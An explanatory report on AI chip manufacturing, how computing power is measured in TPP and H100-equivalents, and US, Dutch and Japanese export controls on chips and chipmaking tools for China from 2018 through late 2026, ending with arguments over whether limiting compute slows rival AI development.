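# Chip manufacturing in the United States, Taiwan and China, and computing power as leverage over AI

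## How advanced chips are made and how AI computing power is measured

An AI chip is a processor specialised for the arithmetic used in artificial intelligence, mainly multiplying and adding very large tables of numbers. Developers connect thousands of these chips to train a model like the ones behind ChatGPT, and use thousands more to run it for users. People in the field call this capacity "compute". American companies design most of the leading AI chips, and Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes nearly all of them, mostly in Taiwan. Chinese companies also design AI chips, but China's factories lag behind TSMC's in quality and volume.

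Since 2018 the United States and several of its allies have used that concentration as leverage. They limit what China can buy through export controls, which require a government licence to sell listed goods abroad. The controls first covered certain machines and orders from certain companies, and since October 2022 they have also covered the most advanced AI chips. The Chinese government began a large investment programme in its own chip industry in 2014 and still funds it. Officials, companies and researchers disagree on whether the limits have slowed Chinese AI, partly for political reasons and partly because a count of chips means little without information on how good the chips are and what work they suit.

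### From design to data centre

The American company Nvidia launched the H100 in 2022, and it was the world's most widely used AI chip for the next two years. By late 2025 Nvidia had sold about half of all AI chips, according to *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that keeps public databases of AI hardware and models. Like most chip designers, Nvidia owns no chip factories, or fabs. Its engineers start from a list of requirements, write a detailed description of the logic, and turn that into a physical layout using electronic design automation software licensed from specialist companies. Designers can also license ready-made blocks of circuitry from other vendors.

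A chip's layout has to suit one factory's process, so a designer that loses its manufacturer cannot just send the same files to another one. According to Grunewald and Phenicie's *How AI Chips Are Made*, the factory gives the designer a kit with the data needed to draw and check a chip for its process, and designing a leading AI chip takes a year or longer. Some companies split the design work. Google, for instance, decides the overall architecture of its AI chip, the TPU, while the chip company Broadcom does the physical design and places the orders with TSMC.

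TSMC is a foundry, a company that makes chips to other companies' designs. China's leading foundry is SMIC. A foundry buys wafers, which are discs of extremely pure silicon usually 300 millimetres across, from materials companies. It also needs a set of photomasks, which are plates that work like stencils. Each photomask has the pattern for one layer of the chip.

Then the fab runs the wafer through a loop of steps, with machines from specialised equipment makers:

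1. A deposition machine lays down a thin film of material, and another tool coats it with a light-sensitive chemical.
2. A lithography machine shines ultraviolet light through the photomask onto the coating. Developing the coating, much as one develops photographic film, leaves a pattern of gaps.
3. An etching machine removes the material under the gaps, and the fab washes off the rest of the coating.

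Between rounds, other machines implant atoms that change how the silicon conducts electricity, polish the surface flat and inspect for defects. The early rounds form the transistors, the tiny switches that do the computing, and later rounds build the metal wiring above them. The process takes hundreds of steps, and a fault in any of them can ruin a chip. A fab also needs good etching, deposition and inspection tools to make advanced chips, though arguments about export controls focus mostly on lithography.

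The finished wafer carries dozens of copies of a large AI processor, called dies. A packaging company or the foundry itself saws the wafer into separate dies and tests them. The share that work is called the yield. A wafer costs about the same to process however many of its dies work, so yield largely determines the cost of a chip.

A working die needs memory that can keep up with it before it can serve as an AI chip. Memory companies supply high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of several memory dies stacked on top of each other, with vertical wires running through the silicon. HBM is now the most expensive component of an AI chip. A further step, advanced packaging, joins it to the processor. TSMC's version, CoWoS, places the processor and the HBM stacks side by side on a thin slab of silicon called an interposer, which holds far denser wiring than a circuit board could. The H100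 package has six stacks around one processor die, and Nvidia enables five of them in the most common versions.

Newer chips contain more than one processor die, which can make shipment figures confusing. When Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, announced in late 2025 that the company had shipped six million of its new Blackwell processors, he was counting dies. Each Blackwell chip holds two, so Epoch AI halved the number.

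After final tests at extreme temperatures and voltages, the chip goes to a server maker such as Dell or Supermicro, which mounts it on a board with ordinary processors, power supplies and network connections. A server commonly holds eight H100s. Cloud companies and AI developers then install thousands of these servers in a data centre, which also needs switches, storage, cooling and a great deal of electricity. A current AI chip draws about 1,000 watts, and the rest of the data centre brings the total per chip to roughly twice that.

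### Process nodes and lithography

Each generation of chip manufacturing technology is called a process node and is named after a length, such as 7nm, 5nm or 3nm (a nanometre, or nm, is a billionth of a metre). According to WikiChip's *Technology Node*, the number used to refer to real features of a transistor, such as the length of the gate that switches its current, but it no longer has an exact meaning. *The Node Is Nonsense*, an article in *IEEE Spectrum*, gives the example of Intel's 22nm node of 2011, whose transistors had gates 26nm long and fins 8nm wide, with nothing on the chip measuring 22nm. The names are still useful for ranking nodes, at least within one company's products, because a smaller number means smaller, more densely packed transistors.

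Smaller transistors save energy for a simple physical reason. To switch a transistor, the circuit has to charge or discharge it and the wire attached to it, and the energy this takes is roughly

energy per switch ≈ C × V²

where C is the capacitance (how much charge the transistor and wire hold per volt) and V is the operating voltage. Shrinking the parts lowers C and often allows a slightly lower V. Suppose a new node cuts capacitance by 30 percent and voltage by 10 percent. The energy per switch falls to 0.70 × 0.81, or 57 percent of what it was, and the same number of watts pays for about 1.8 times as much switching. More transistors also fit on each die, so the designer can add more arithmetic units.

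Epoch AI finds that Nvidia's B200 of 2024 does about three times as much computation per watt as its A100 of 2020. The B200 is made on a newer node, but better chip architecture and arithmetic with shorter, less precise numbers have also contributed to recent progress. A good designer can therefore make up part of the disadvantage of an older node. But a company stuck on an old node has lost one of the main sources of improvement, and needs more chips and more electricity to do the same amount of computation.

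What stands between an old node and a new one is, above all, lithography. The finest pattern that a machine can print in one exposure follows from a formula that optical engineers call the Rayleigh criterion:

smallest feature = k₁ × wavelength ÷ NA

NA, the numerical aperture, describes how wide a cone of light the optics gather, and k₁ covers everything else that engineers can improve, though it cannot physically go below 0.25. The most advanced deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines use laser light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres and print features down to 38 nanometres, according to *Light and lasers* by the Dutch company ASML. ASML is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which use light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. The first EUV machines have an NA of 0.33 and print features down to 13 nanometres, while a newer series with an NA of 0.55 reaches 8 nanometres. EUV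 light has a wavelength 14 times shorter than that of DUV, but the first EUV machines print only about three times finer because the best DUV machines put water between the lens and the wafer, which gives them an NA of 1.35.

EUV is much harder to produce and to handle. Air and glass absorb it, so the machine works in a vacuum and steers the light with mirrors. To make the light, the machine fires droplets of molten tin, each about 25 thousandths of a millimetre wide, into the path of a laser. One pulse flattens a droplet, and a stronger one turns it into a plasma that gives off EUV light. This happens 50,000 times a second. ASML spent more than €6 billion over 17 years on the technology, according to its *EUV lithography systems*. The same source reports that chipmakers use the machines with 13-nanometre resolution for their 3nm nodes, which shows that node names are only loosely related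 to physical dimensions.

Chipmakers reserve EUV for the most intricate layers and print the rest with DUV, so even the newest fabs need both. A fab without EUV can still get below 38 nanometres by splitting a dense pattern between two or more masks and exposing the same layer several times, with each exposure filling in gaps left by the one before. This lets chipmakers go several nodes further with DUV, but it takes more time and lowers yield.

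### Training a model and running it

An AI model consists of numbers, called parameters or weights, that determine how it turns an input into an output. To train a language model, developers feed it enormous amounts of text, repeatedly compare its predictions with the words that actually come next, and adjust the weights slightly each time. Running the trained model to produce answers, called inference, leaves the weights unchanged. Training and inference both need many chips working together, but for different reasons.

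Training a large AI model takes many chips because it requires so much arithmetic. An H100 performs at most about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second on 8-bit numbers, where one operation is a single multiplication or addition. At that rate, one H100 would need about 1,600 years to complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations. Twenty thousand of them would finish in 29 days, or in 73 days at 40 percent of that rate, which is closer to what large clusters achieve. OpenAI reportedly trained GPT-4, its leading model of 2023, on 25,000 A100s.

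The chips in such a training run split the data and the model between them and must exchange results after each step before starting the next. If the links between them are slow, expensive processors sit idle. Training is therefore easiest with all the chips on one site, as McGuire notes in *China's AI Chip Deficit*. That analysis, written for the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, argues for keeping the controls.

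Producing an answer with a model takes far less arithmetic than training it, and memory is usually the constraint. A model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the chips must read the weights from memory again for every token. A model with 400 billion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up 400 gigabytes, and an H100 holds 80. Eight H100s in one server can hold the model and together read 26.8 terabytes a second. If the model uses all its weights for every token, each pass through them takes about 15 milliseconds, so one user gets at most 67 tokens a second, however fast the processors calculate. Nvidia's H200 has the same arithmetic speed as the H100 but faster memory, and eight of them would raise that limit to 96 tokens a second.

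*Why the Best GPU Doesn't Always Win*, an essay from the venture capital firm Wing, gives a rough estimate of the imbalance: a chip generating text for only a few users performs one or two operations for each byte it loads, although it is designed for two or three hundred. Companies raise this ratio by serving many users in one batch, so that reading the weights once produces a token for each user. Batching takes more memory, because the chips have to store every user's conversation.

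Manufacturers respond to both needs by selling chips in tightly linked groups. Nvidia now ships most of its newest chips in racks of 72. Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, links 384 of its Ascend 910C processors into one system to make up for each chip's weaker performance.

### The units of measurement

AI computing power is measured in operations per second. A chip's speed depends on the length of the numbers it processes, which is measured in bits. Halving the length roughly doubles the speed, and over the past decade AI developers have moved from 32-bit numbers to 8-bit and 4-bit ones without losing much accuracy. A quoted speed is therefore close to useless without the bit length, and a manufacturer can make a chip look twice as fast by quoting its speed for shorter numbers.

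American regulators get round the problem by multiplying the two. Their measure is total processing performance (TPP), and its current definition comes from the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023); the bureau is the part of the US Commerce Department that writes export rules. In simple terms:

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bit length

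A chip that performs 300 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers has a TPP of 4,800, and so does one that performs 600 trillion on 8-bit numbers. If a chip's TPP differs between formats, the highest one applies. Only dense operations count, so a manufacturer may not claim extra speed for skipping zeros. Introl's *BIS Reverses Course* lists the H200 at 989.5 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gives it a TPP of 15,832. The H100 has the same TPP.

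The 2023 rule also uses performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the processor dies in square millimetres, excluding memory. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes it as a proxy for how advanced a chip is, since better designs and newer nodes fit more computation into the same area. It lets regulators set a low TPP limit without restricting older chips that exceed it only because they are large.

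Neither measure includes memory. The usual measure for that is memory bandwidth, the amount of data a chip can read from its memory each second. The H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory and reads 3.35 terabytes a second, according to *AI Chips for LLM Inference* by SemiAnalysis, a chip industry research firm. The H200 has 141 gigabytes and reads 4.8 terabytes a second, and the B200 has 180 gigabytes and reads 8 terabytes a second. Regulators now use memory bandwidth too. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which opened a path for H200 sales to China, sets ceilings of 21,000 on TPP and 6,500 gigabytes a second on memory bandwidth.

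To add up chips of different kinds, researchers convert them into H100-equivalents, or H100e. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* divides a chip's peak rate of dense 8-bit operations by the H100's, then multiplies by the number of chips. Google's seventh-generation TPU is rated at 2.3, so a million of them count as 2.3 million H100e. For most chips, dividing the TPP by 15,832 gives the same answer. The TPP of 4,800 in the American rules therefore equals about 0.3 H100e, and the newer ceiling of 21,000 equals about 1.3.

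### One cluster, converted

The combined computing power of different Nvidia chips can be expressed in H100 equivalents (H100e). Epoch AI's *Estimating the costs of AI chip production* counts 147,645 A100s as 46,554 H100e, or 0.315 each. The B200 performs 9,000 trillion 4-bit operations a second, which implies about 4,500 trillion at 8 bits, or 2.27 times the H100's 1,979 trillion.

| Chip | Number | H100e per chip | H100e in total |
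|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 10,000 | 0.315 | 3,150 |
| H100 | 4,000 | 1 | 4,000 |
| H200 | 4,000 | 1 | 4,000 |
| B200 | 2,000 | 2.27 | 4,540 |
| All | 20,000 | | 15,690 |

The A100s make up half of the company's chips but only a fifth of its compute. Counting chips would have overstated the company's compute by more than a quarter, and would not have shown that the 2,000 newest chips contribute more than the 10,000 oldest.

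The total doesn't account for differences in memory. The H100s and the H200s each add 4,000 to it, although the H200s hold 76 percent more memory and read it 43 percent faster, which can matter more than arithmetic for running a model. Epoch AI's *AI chips*, a page of summaries from November 2026, includes a new index that rates chips for inference by their arithmetic, their memory and the links between chips. By that index, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year, while 8-bit compute grew 2.6 times.

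H100e figures also don't account for networking. Suppose the company uses all 20,000 chips for one training run and gives each an equal share of the work. Each step takes as long as the slowest chips need, so the cluster performs like 20,000 A100s, or 6,300 H100e. The company would do better to leave the A100s out. Engineers can divide the work unevenly, but that takes effort, and no division helps much if the chips are in different cities with slow connections between them. National H100e totals count chips regardless of location, and Epoch AI's sales figures also include chips that a customer has received but not yet switched on.

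Software makes the most difference when the chips come from different companies. Programmers have spent many years adapting their tools to Nvidia's processors and far less time on Huawei's. McGuire writes that the Ascend 910C's specifications approach the H100's, but researchers at DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, found that it delivers about 60 percent of the H100's performance. Nvidia's chips also fall short of their specifications, but measuring in H100e means assuming that every chip falls short by the same proportion. The unit is therefore fairly reliable for comparing one Nvidia generation with the next, but it probably overstates the computing power of Huawei's chips.

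The conversion to H100e also assumes that the chips keep working, so two otherwise identical chips get the same rating even if one fails three times as often. If each of the company's 20,000 chips breaks down once in five years on average, about eleven fail each day, and a single failure can halt a training run until engineers restart it from the last saved copy.

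## What the United States and its allies have restricted since 2018

### One machine and one company

The first restriction was on an EUV lithography system that SMIC ordered from ASML in 2018. The Dutch government initially granted an export licence, but let it lapse in 2019 after American officials pressed it to stop the sale. ASML has never delivered an EUV machine to mainland China. The Dutch needed no new law to block the sale, because they and some forty other countries already controlled EUV machines under the Wassenaar Arrangement, an agreement on exports of goods with military uses. But SMIC could still buy ASML's best DUV machines and use them to expose the same layer several times.

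In May 2019 the US Commerce Department put Huawei on the Entity List, which names organisations that suppliers need a licence to serve. Applications faced a "presumption of denial", meaning that officials would refuse a licence unless the applicant persuaded them otherwise. The restriction applied to chips made abroad only if controlled American content made up more than 25 percent of their value. TSMC concluded that its chips were below that threshold and continued to make Huawei's processors, including the Ascend AI chips.

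The department closed this gap in 2020 with a new version of the foreign direct product rule, which extends US law to foreign goods produced with American technology, software or machines. Every advanced fab uses American machines, so the rule applied to TSMC in Taiwan. The May version covered chips that Huawei had designed, and in August the department added chips that Huawei bought from other designers. TSMC stopped shipping to Huawei in mid-September, but Huawei had used the 120 days of notice to build a large stock. Most later American controls on chips also rely on the foreign direct product rule.

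The United States added SMIC to the Entity List in December 2020 on milder terms, with a presumption of denial only for items "uniquely required" to make chips at 10nm and below. Few machines are used for only one node, so suppliers could still get licences for most of what SMIC wanted.

### Limits for a whole country

On 7 October 2022, the Bureau of Industry and Security extended its restrictions from named companies to the whole of China. An AI chip needed a licence only if it had both a processing performance of at least 4,800, calculated much like today's TPP, and links to other chips that carried at least 600 gigabytes a second. Nvidia's A100 met both conditions, with a score of 4,992 and links of exactly 600 gigabytes a second. The H100 exceeded both limits easily.

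Nvidia responded by introducing chips for China with slower links, the A800 in late 2022 and the H800 in March 2023. Both had links of 400 gigabytes a second. The H800 calculates as fast as an H100 for AI work, so each one that Nvidia sold to China counts as a full H100-equivalent. The slower links reduce efficiency in large training runs, but engineers can work around part of the loss. For about a year, then, the best-known American chip control made Chinese buyers' computing somewhat less efficient but reduced their raw computing power very little.

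The rule also covered chip factories. American suppliers needed a licence to equip or service Chinese fabs that made processors at 16nm or 14nm and below, or memory above set levels of density. US citizens and residents needed one to help such fabs in person, and American equipment companies withdrew staff from Chinese plants within days. But Dutch and Japanese companies could still sell their own machines. Because the control depended on what a fab made, suppliers also had to judge whether a customer's new production line was really for older chips.

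Japan and the Netherlands added their own controls in 2023, after months of talks with Washington. Japan began to require licences for 23 types of chipmaking equipment on 23 July. On 1 September, the Dutch government began to require them for ASML's more precise DUV machines, starting with the NXT:2000i. The Dutch rule covered machines that align one layer with the next to within 1.5 nanometres. Repeated exposure of the same layer depends on precise alignment. The rule at first left out ASML's older NXT:1980i, which aligns less precisely but well enough for 7nm chips. The United States restricted that model for advanced Chinese fabs in October 2023, and the Dutch took over the licensing in September 2024. ASML had licences to deliver many of the newer machines until the end of 2023, and Chinese chipmakers bought heavily.

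The Bureau of Industry and Security rewrote its chip limits in October 2023. It dropped the condition on links, so a total processing performance (TPP) of 4,800 was enough to restrict a chip. To stop companies from splitting a powerful processor into several small ones, it also restricted chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 if their performance density was at least 5.92. Exporters could sell weaker chips to China, but they had to notify the bureau first if a chip had a TPP of at least 2,400, or at least 1,600 with a performance density of at least 3.2.

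These limits ended sales of the A800 and H800. The rule took effect on 17 November, but on 23 October the government told Nvidia to apply it to data centre chips immediately. Nvidia then designed the H20, which has a TPP of 2,368. Dividing that by a die area of about 814 square millimetres gives a density of 2.9, so the chip was just below both limits.

An H20 counts as only 0.15 H100-equivalents, but it holds 96 gigabytes of memory and reads 4 terabytes a second, both more than the H100. Eight H20s could run the 400-billion-weight model described earlier at up to 80 tokens a second for one user, compared with 67 on eight H100s. Regulators had limited arithmetic but not memory, so Nvidia could legally sell China a chip that was poor for training but very good for generating text.

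The 2023 rule also applied to Chinese companies abroad. From 17 November 2023, exporters needed a licence to send advanced AI chips to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, wherever the chips were going, according to *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement for exports*, a note by the law firm Hogan Lovells. A foreign company without a Chinese parent could still buy the chips in many countries and rent them to a Chinese developer.

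### Memory controls and the reversals of 2025

In December 2024 the US Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls* restricted HBM. It covers memory with a bandwidth density above 2 gigabytes a second per square millimetre, which every HBM stack then in production exceeded. Most HBM comes from the South Korean companies SK Hynix and Samsung, and the foreign direct product rule brought their products under US law. This was potentially a more serious problem for Huawei than the limits on Nvidia's chips, because Huawei's own AI processors need HBM. But suppliers had until 31 December to comply, and news of the plan had circulated for months, so Chinese companies had time to stock up. HBM already packaged with a processor was exempt from the new threshold, so Nvidia's H20 could still go to China with 96 gigabytes of it.

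The Biden administration issued two more rules in January 2025, days before it left office. One required foundries to presume that any advanced processor was a restricted AI chip unless they had good evidence otherwise. A designer with US approval could overcome the presumption, as could a trusted packaging company that confirmed that the finished chip had fewer than 30 billion transistors, compared with 80 billion in an H100. The rule came a few months after the research firm TechInsights found that a Huawei AI chip contained a die made by TSMC, apparently ordered through another Chinese company.

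The other was the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences for advanced AI chips almost everywhere, with broad exemptions for close allies. Most other countries, including India and Singapore, would each have been limited to 790 million TPP through 2027, or about 50,000 H100-equivalents, though approved companies would have had ways to exceed the limit. Exporters did not have to comply with most of the rule until 15 May 2025, according to *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, a trade law firm's summary. Two days before that deadline, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. Buyers in Malaysia or Thailand could therefore keep importing the newest Nvidia chips without a licence, provided they had no Chinese parent company.

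In April 2025 the US government began requiring Nvidia to get a licence to sell the H20 chip to China, which stopped sales. In July it said it would grant licences, and in August it began issuing them after Nvidia agreed to give it 15 percent of the revenue. By then Chinese officials were discouraging companies from buying the chip. An analysis that treats April 2025 as the end of H20 supply therefore combines a formal restriction of about four months with a later period of weak demand that had a different cause.

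In September 2025 the bureau extended the Entity List to affiliates of listed companies, in practice those that they own at least half of. Before that, a listed company could set up a subsidiary under a new name, and suppliers had no automatic duty to refuse it. The new rule lasted six weeks. After a trade truce with China, the bureau suspended it for a year in *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2025), and later extended the suspension to 10 January 2027 in *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026).

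### H200 sales and foreign subsidiaries

In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to China if the US government received 25 percent of the proceeds. On 15 January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security issued a rule that replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review, with no default answer, for chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The bureau gives the H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples. The H200's TPP is more than three times the 2023 limit. The new ceilings are just above the MI325X's specifications, and Nvidia's B200 exceeds both.

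The conditions are strict on paper:

- Shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed 50 percent of the number that customers in the United States have received for use there. If American customers have received 600,000 H200s, China can get at most 300,000.
- The exporter must certify that the sales will not delay American orders or take foundry capacity away from them.
- An independent laboratory with its headquarters in the United States must test the chips there before export. It may test a sample from each batch.
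- The Chinese buyer must screen its own customers, and the application must list remote users from China and seven other places, including Russia and Iran.

The cap applies to each product separately and does not set a total for China. A chip designed only for the Chinese market cannot use this path, because the cap is half of a product's American sales and such a chip has none. Exports to China from other countries and sales to Chinese companies' sites abroad still face a presumption of denial. Chips from Taiwan therefore have to pass through the United States on their way to China. The bureau expected the change to bring only about 100 more licence applications a year, but one application can cover a great many chips.

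On 31 May 2026 the bureau issued guidance on whether the headquarters requirement of 2023 still applied to the most powerful chips when they went to Chinese companies' sites abroad. The bureau had moved that requirement into the AI Diffusion Rule in January 2025 and stopped enforcing the rule four months later, so exporters could argue that a Chinese company's Malaysian subsidiary no longer needed a licence. Hogan Lovells report that the bureau rejected this reading. It also treats violations as a matter of strict liability, so an exporter can break the law without knowing who owns the buyer. Data centres that had already received such chips could go on using them until further notice. It is hard to say whether the requirement was really in force between May 2025 and May 2026.

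### Rented chips, foundries and Megaspeed

These restrictions did not stop Chinese developers from renting computing power abroad. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had concluded in 2009, and confirmed in 2014, that providing computing power over a network was not an export, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. A Chinese company that could not import an Nvidia B200 chip could therefore lawfully use one in Malaysia over the internet.

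The government changed this in November 2026, and events at Nvidia strongly influenced the timing. Leaks in the week after the midterm elections of 3 November drew attention to Megaspeed, a Singapore company under investigation for supplying American computing power to Chinese customers. According to *Recursive Self-Denial*, an analysis by Rhodium Group, a research firm that studies China's economy, reports followed that the Commerce Department had paused its inquiry after Nvidia's chief lawyer contacted the bureau. Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive at the board's request, though he has since returned. The bureau released the new rule within days, and its press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), credits the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing it. Rhodium Group calls the rule the biggest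 move on technology controls of Trump's second term.

The rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) went on public display on 16 November and took effect on 19 November. It has three main parts.

The first concerns data centres anywhere in the world. A supplier now needs a licence if it knows the chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or parents in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), another law firm's guide, gives the threshold as a combined TPP of 12 million. That equals about 758 H100s, or fewer than five of Nvidia's 72-chip racks. At the speeds given earlier, 758 H100s would take more than five years to finish a training run that 20,000 complete in 73 days. Computing power below the threshold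 is therefore enough for small projects but hardly for a frontier model, meaning one at or near the highest capability of its time.

Linked data centres count as one, so operators cannot avoid the limit by dividing customers among sites that share work. Customers may still be able to rent from several unconnected operators. Operators that already served Chinese companies above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence to continue. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, which pick products or videos for users. This exemption may be difficult to police when a data centre serves both recommendation and model development for the same Chinese customer.

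The second part requires licences for advanced AI chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which the government considers likely routes for diversion to China. Companies with American headquarters or parents are exempt if the exporter files reports. Suppliers reacted quickly. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), written for SemiAnalysis, cites a South Korean press report that Nvidia had told its manufacturing partners to halt AI server shipments to four Southeast Asian countries.

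The third part limits how foundries and packaging companies can overcome the presumption of January 2025. Some of the ways to do so are now closed to chip designers that are based, or have a parent company based, in countries to which AI chips can't be exported without a licence. The change mattered because the earlier controls had not cut all Chinese AI chip designers off from foreign foundries. *美国新规收紧中国芯片企业海外代工渠道 影响何如？* (2026), an article in the Chinese business publication Caixin, reports that several of them had still been using the supply chains of Samsung and TSMC. The rule also formally repealed the AI Diffusion Rule, which the government had stopped enforcing eighteen months earlier.

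On 23 November the Commerce Department added Megaspeed and six related companies to the Entity List (Liang, 2026, *Megaspeed on US blacklist*). The seven companies are in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. Suppliers now need a licence to send them anything subject to US export law, and applications face a presumption of denial. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026), published on a small news site, notes that the department based the listing on a significant risk of diversion and did not find that any had occurred. American and Singaporean investigations continue. While the affiliates rule is suspended, the listing does not automatically extend to other companies the seven may own.

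One gap in the controls is that a Chinese company may legally build a data centre in the United States and use it from abroad, as Nanos and colleagues note. The Remote Access Security Act, a bill before Congress, would extend export control law to the remote use of controlled hardware, giving the bureau's new policy a firmer legal basis. The House of Representatives passed it by 369 votes to 22, according to Introl's *Remote Access Security Act*. The MATCH Act, which covers chipmaking machines, would press allied governments to align their controls with American ones. On 4 December 2026, Nanos and colleagues still described both as forthcoming legislation.

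### When the controls could first have had an effect

The official start date of an export control is often the wrong dividing line for comparing Chinese AI before and after the control. Buyers use stockpiles, switch to permitted products or rent computing power. Chips also stay useful for years after delivery, and developers choose their hardware months before they release a model. DeepSeek, for example, released its V3 model in December 2024, fourteen months after Nvidia had to stop selling the H800 chips used to train it. A study that found no slowdown in Chinese models during 2023 would provide almost no evidence about the effect of the October 2022 chip limits, because the H800 was on sale for most of that year.

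The last column of the table gives estimates for the supply of chips or machines. Effects on published models would usually come six months to a year later. Smuggling could delay or weaken any of these effects.

| Measure | In force | What delayed or weakened it | Earliest likely effect on supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal of EUV to SMIC | 2019 | SMIC's nodes at the time needed only DUV | Early 2020s |
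| Ban on foundries serving Huawei | September 2020 | Huawei's stockpile, orders through other companies | 2021 |
| First US limits on AI chips | 21 October 2022 | A800 and H800 | Late 2023, apart from slower links |
| US limits on chipmaking tools | 7 October 2022 | Stocks, Dutch and Japanese machines | 2023 |
| Japanese and Dutch limits on tools | 23 July and 1 September 2023 | Licences until the end of 2023, early purchases | 2024 |
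| Second US limits on AI chips | 23 October 2023 for Nvidia, 17 November for others | Stocks of H800s, H20, rented chips | 2024 |
| HBM controls | 31 December 2024 | Stockpiles, HBM inside permitted chips | Second half of 2025 |
| AI Diffusion Rule | Never enforced | Abandoned in May 2025 | None |
| Licence requirement for the H20 | April 2025, eased from August | Chips already delivered | Mid-2025, for a few months |
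| H200 rule (a loosening) | 15 January 2026 | Time for licences and testing | Spring 2026 |
| Licences for five diversion-risk countries | 19 November 2026 | 30 days' grace for some shipments under way | Late November 2026 |
| Limits on remote access | 19 November 2026 | 90 days for existing services | Late 2026 for new capacity, February 2027 for existing services |

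## Why control of computing power might slow a rival's AI

Supporters of the controls have different aims, but nearly all of them rely on five premises:

1. AI models become more capable when developers use more compute.
2. Governments can detect, count and withhold chips, but have far less control over data and ideas.
3. The supply of advanced chips passes through a few firms, in countries that the United States can influence.
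4. The rival cannot replace that supply soon.
5. The delay is worth its cost.

Anthropic's *2028* (2026), one of the strongest recent statements of the case, argues that Chinese developers have the talent to keep up and lack only compute, and that the United States and its allies could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months if they closed the remaining gaps. Anthropic develops the Claude models and competes with Chinese developers, so it has a commercial interest in the outcome. *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026), from the British think tank Chatham House, argues the opposite, that a policy centred on hardware no longer suits AI because developers now gain so much from more efficient algorithms and better ways of running models.

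### What scaling laws claim

Scaling laws are formulas that researchers fit to the results of many training runs. They relate compute to a model's loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the next token of text it has not seen. The basic form is

L(C) = A × C^(−α) + L₀

where C is the number of operations used in training and L₀ is the loss that would remain with unlimited compute, because text is partly unpredictable. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, use A = 1070, α = 0.155 and L₀ = 1.7. With these values, ten times more compute removes about 30 percent of the avoidable loss. A model trained with 10²⁶ operations has a loss of 1.800, and a model trained with a seventh of that has 1.835. At a tenth of the scale, the same sevenfold shortage makes a difference of 0.050 instead of 0.035.

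Gundlach and colleagues conclude from such diminishing returns that developers with small budgets will eventually come close to the best models. But it is hard to say what a loss difference of 0.035 means in practice. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026), written a year later by three of the same researchers and two co-authors, shows that this depends on how performance is measured. The paper compares two hypothetical software engineers who use AI. One checks the code every few hours and wants as few errors as possible in each stretch. Success cannot exceed 100 percent, so the difference between an expensive model and a cheap one eventually disappears. The other engineer wants to hand over the longest possible task, which has no upper limit, so the better model can stay ahead indefinitely.

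They also find evidence that underlying capability rises with the logarithm of compute. If so, a rival with a constant sevenfold shortage of compute stays the same number of capability points behind every year, even while percentage scores converge.

*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) provides the best statistical support for the first premise. Mertens and colleagues compared 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025 on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning. Compute explained only about a third of the differences among all the models, but 80 to 90 percent of the performance of those at the frontier. They conclude that no company or country is likely to stay ahead without better access to compute. However, their data end only six months after the first reasoning models were released, and those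 models changed how developers use compute.

A reasoning model writes out many intermediate steps before it answers, so it uses far more compute per question. Developers train such models partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times and training strengthens whatever led to good results. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), the best score on Epoch's capability index has risen by 14 points a year since OpenAI introduced reasoning models in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning.

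Compute still matters under these methods, but the basic formula no longer fully describes its effect. Gundlach and colleagues discuss one proposal in which doubling either training or inference compute makes up for halving the other. They are unsure whether their conclusions hold once models learn from their own attempts instead of human text. The shift to reinforcement learning also matters for the design of controls. Reinforcement learning involves generating a great deal of text, so a chip like the H20 is more useful for it than for conventional training.

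### Why governments reach for chips

The second and third premises draw heavily on *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024). The paper discusses the regulation of AI in general, including safety rules and fairer access, and treats export controls as one example among several. It rates compute high on detectability, excludability, quantifiability and supply chain concentration, and rates data, algorithms and talent no higher than medium on any of the four.

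A cluster of 20,000 H100s draws more than 25 megawatts even before cooling, which is hard to hide. Inspectors can count the chips and look up their specifications. Whoever holds a chip can disconnect other users, and a chip running one customer's work cannot run another's at the same time. None of these limits apply to ideas. The US government tried to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s but failed because anyone with the published method could easily copy it.

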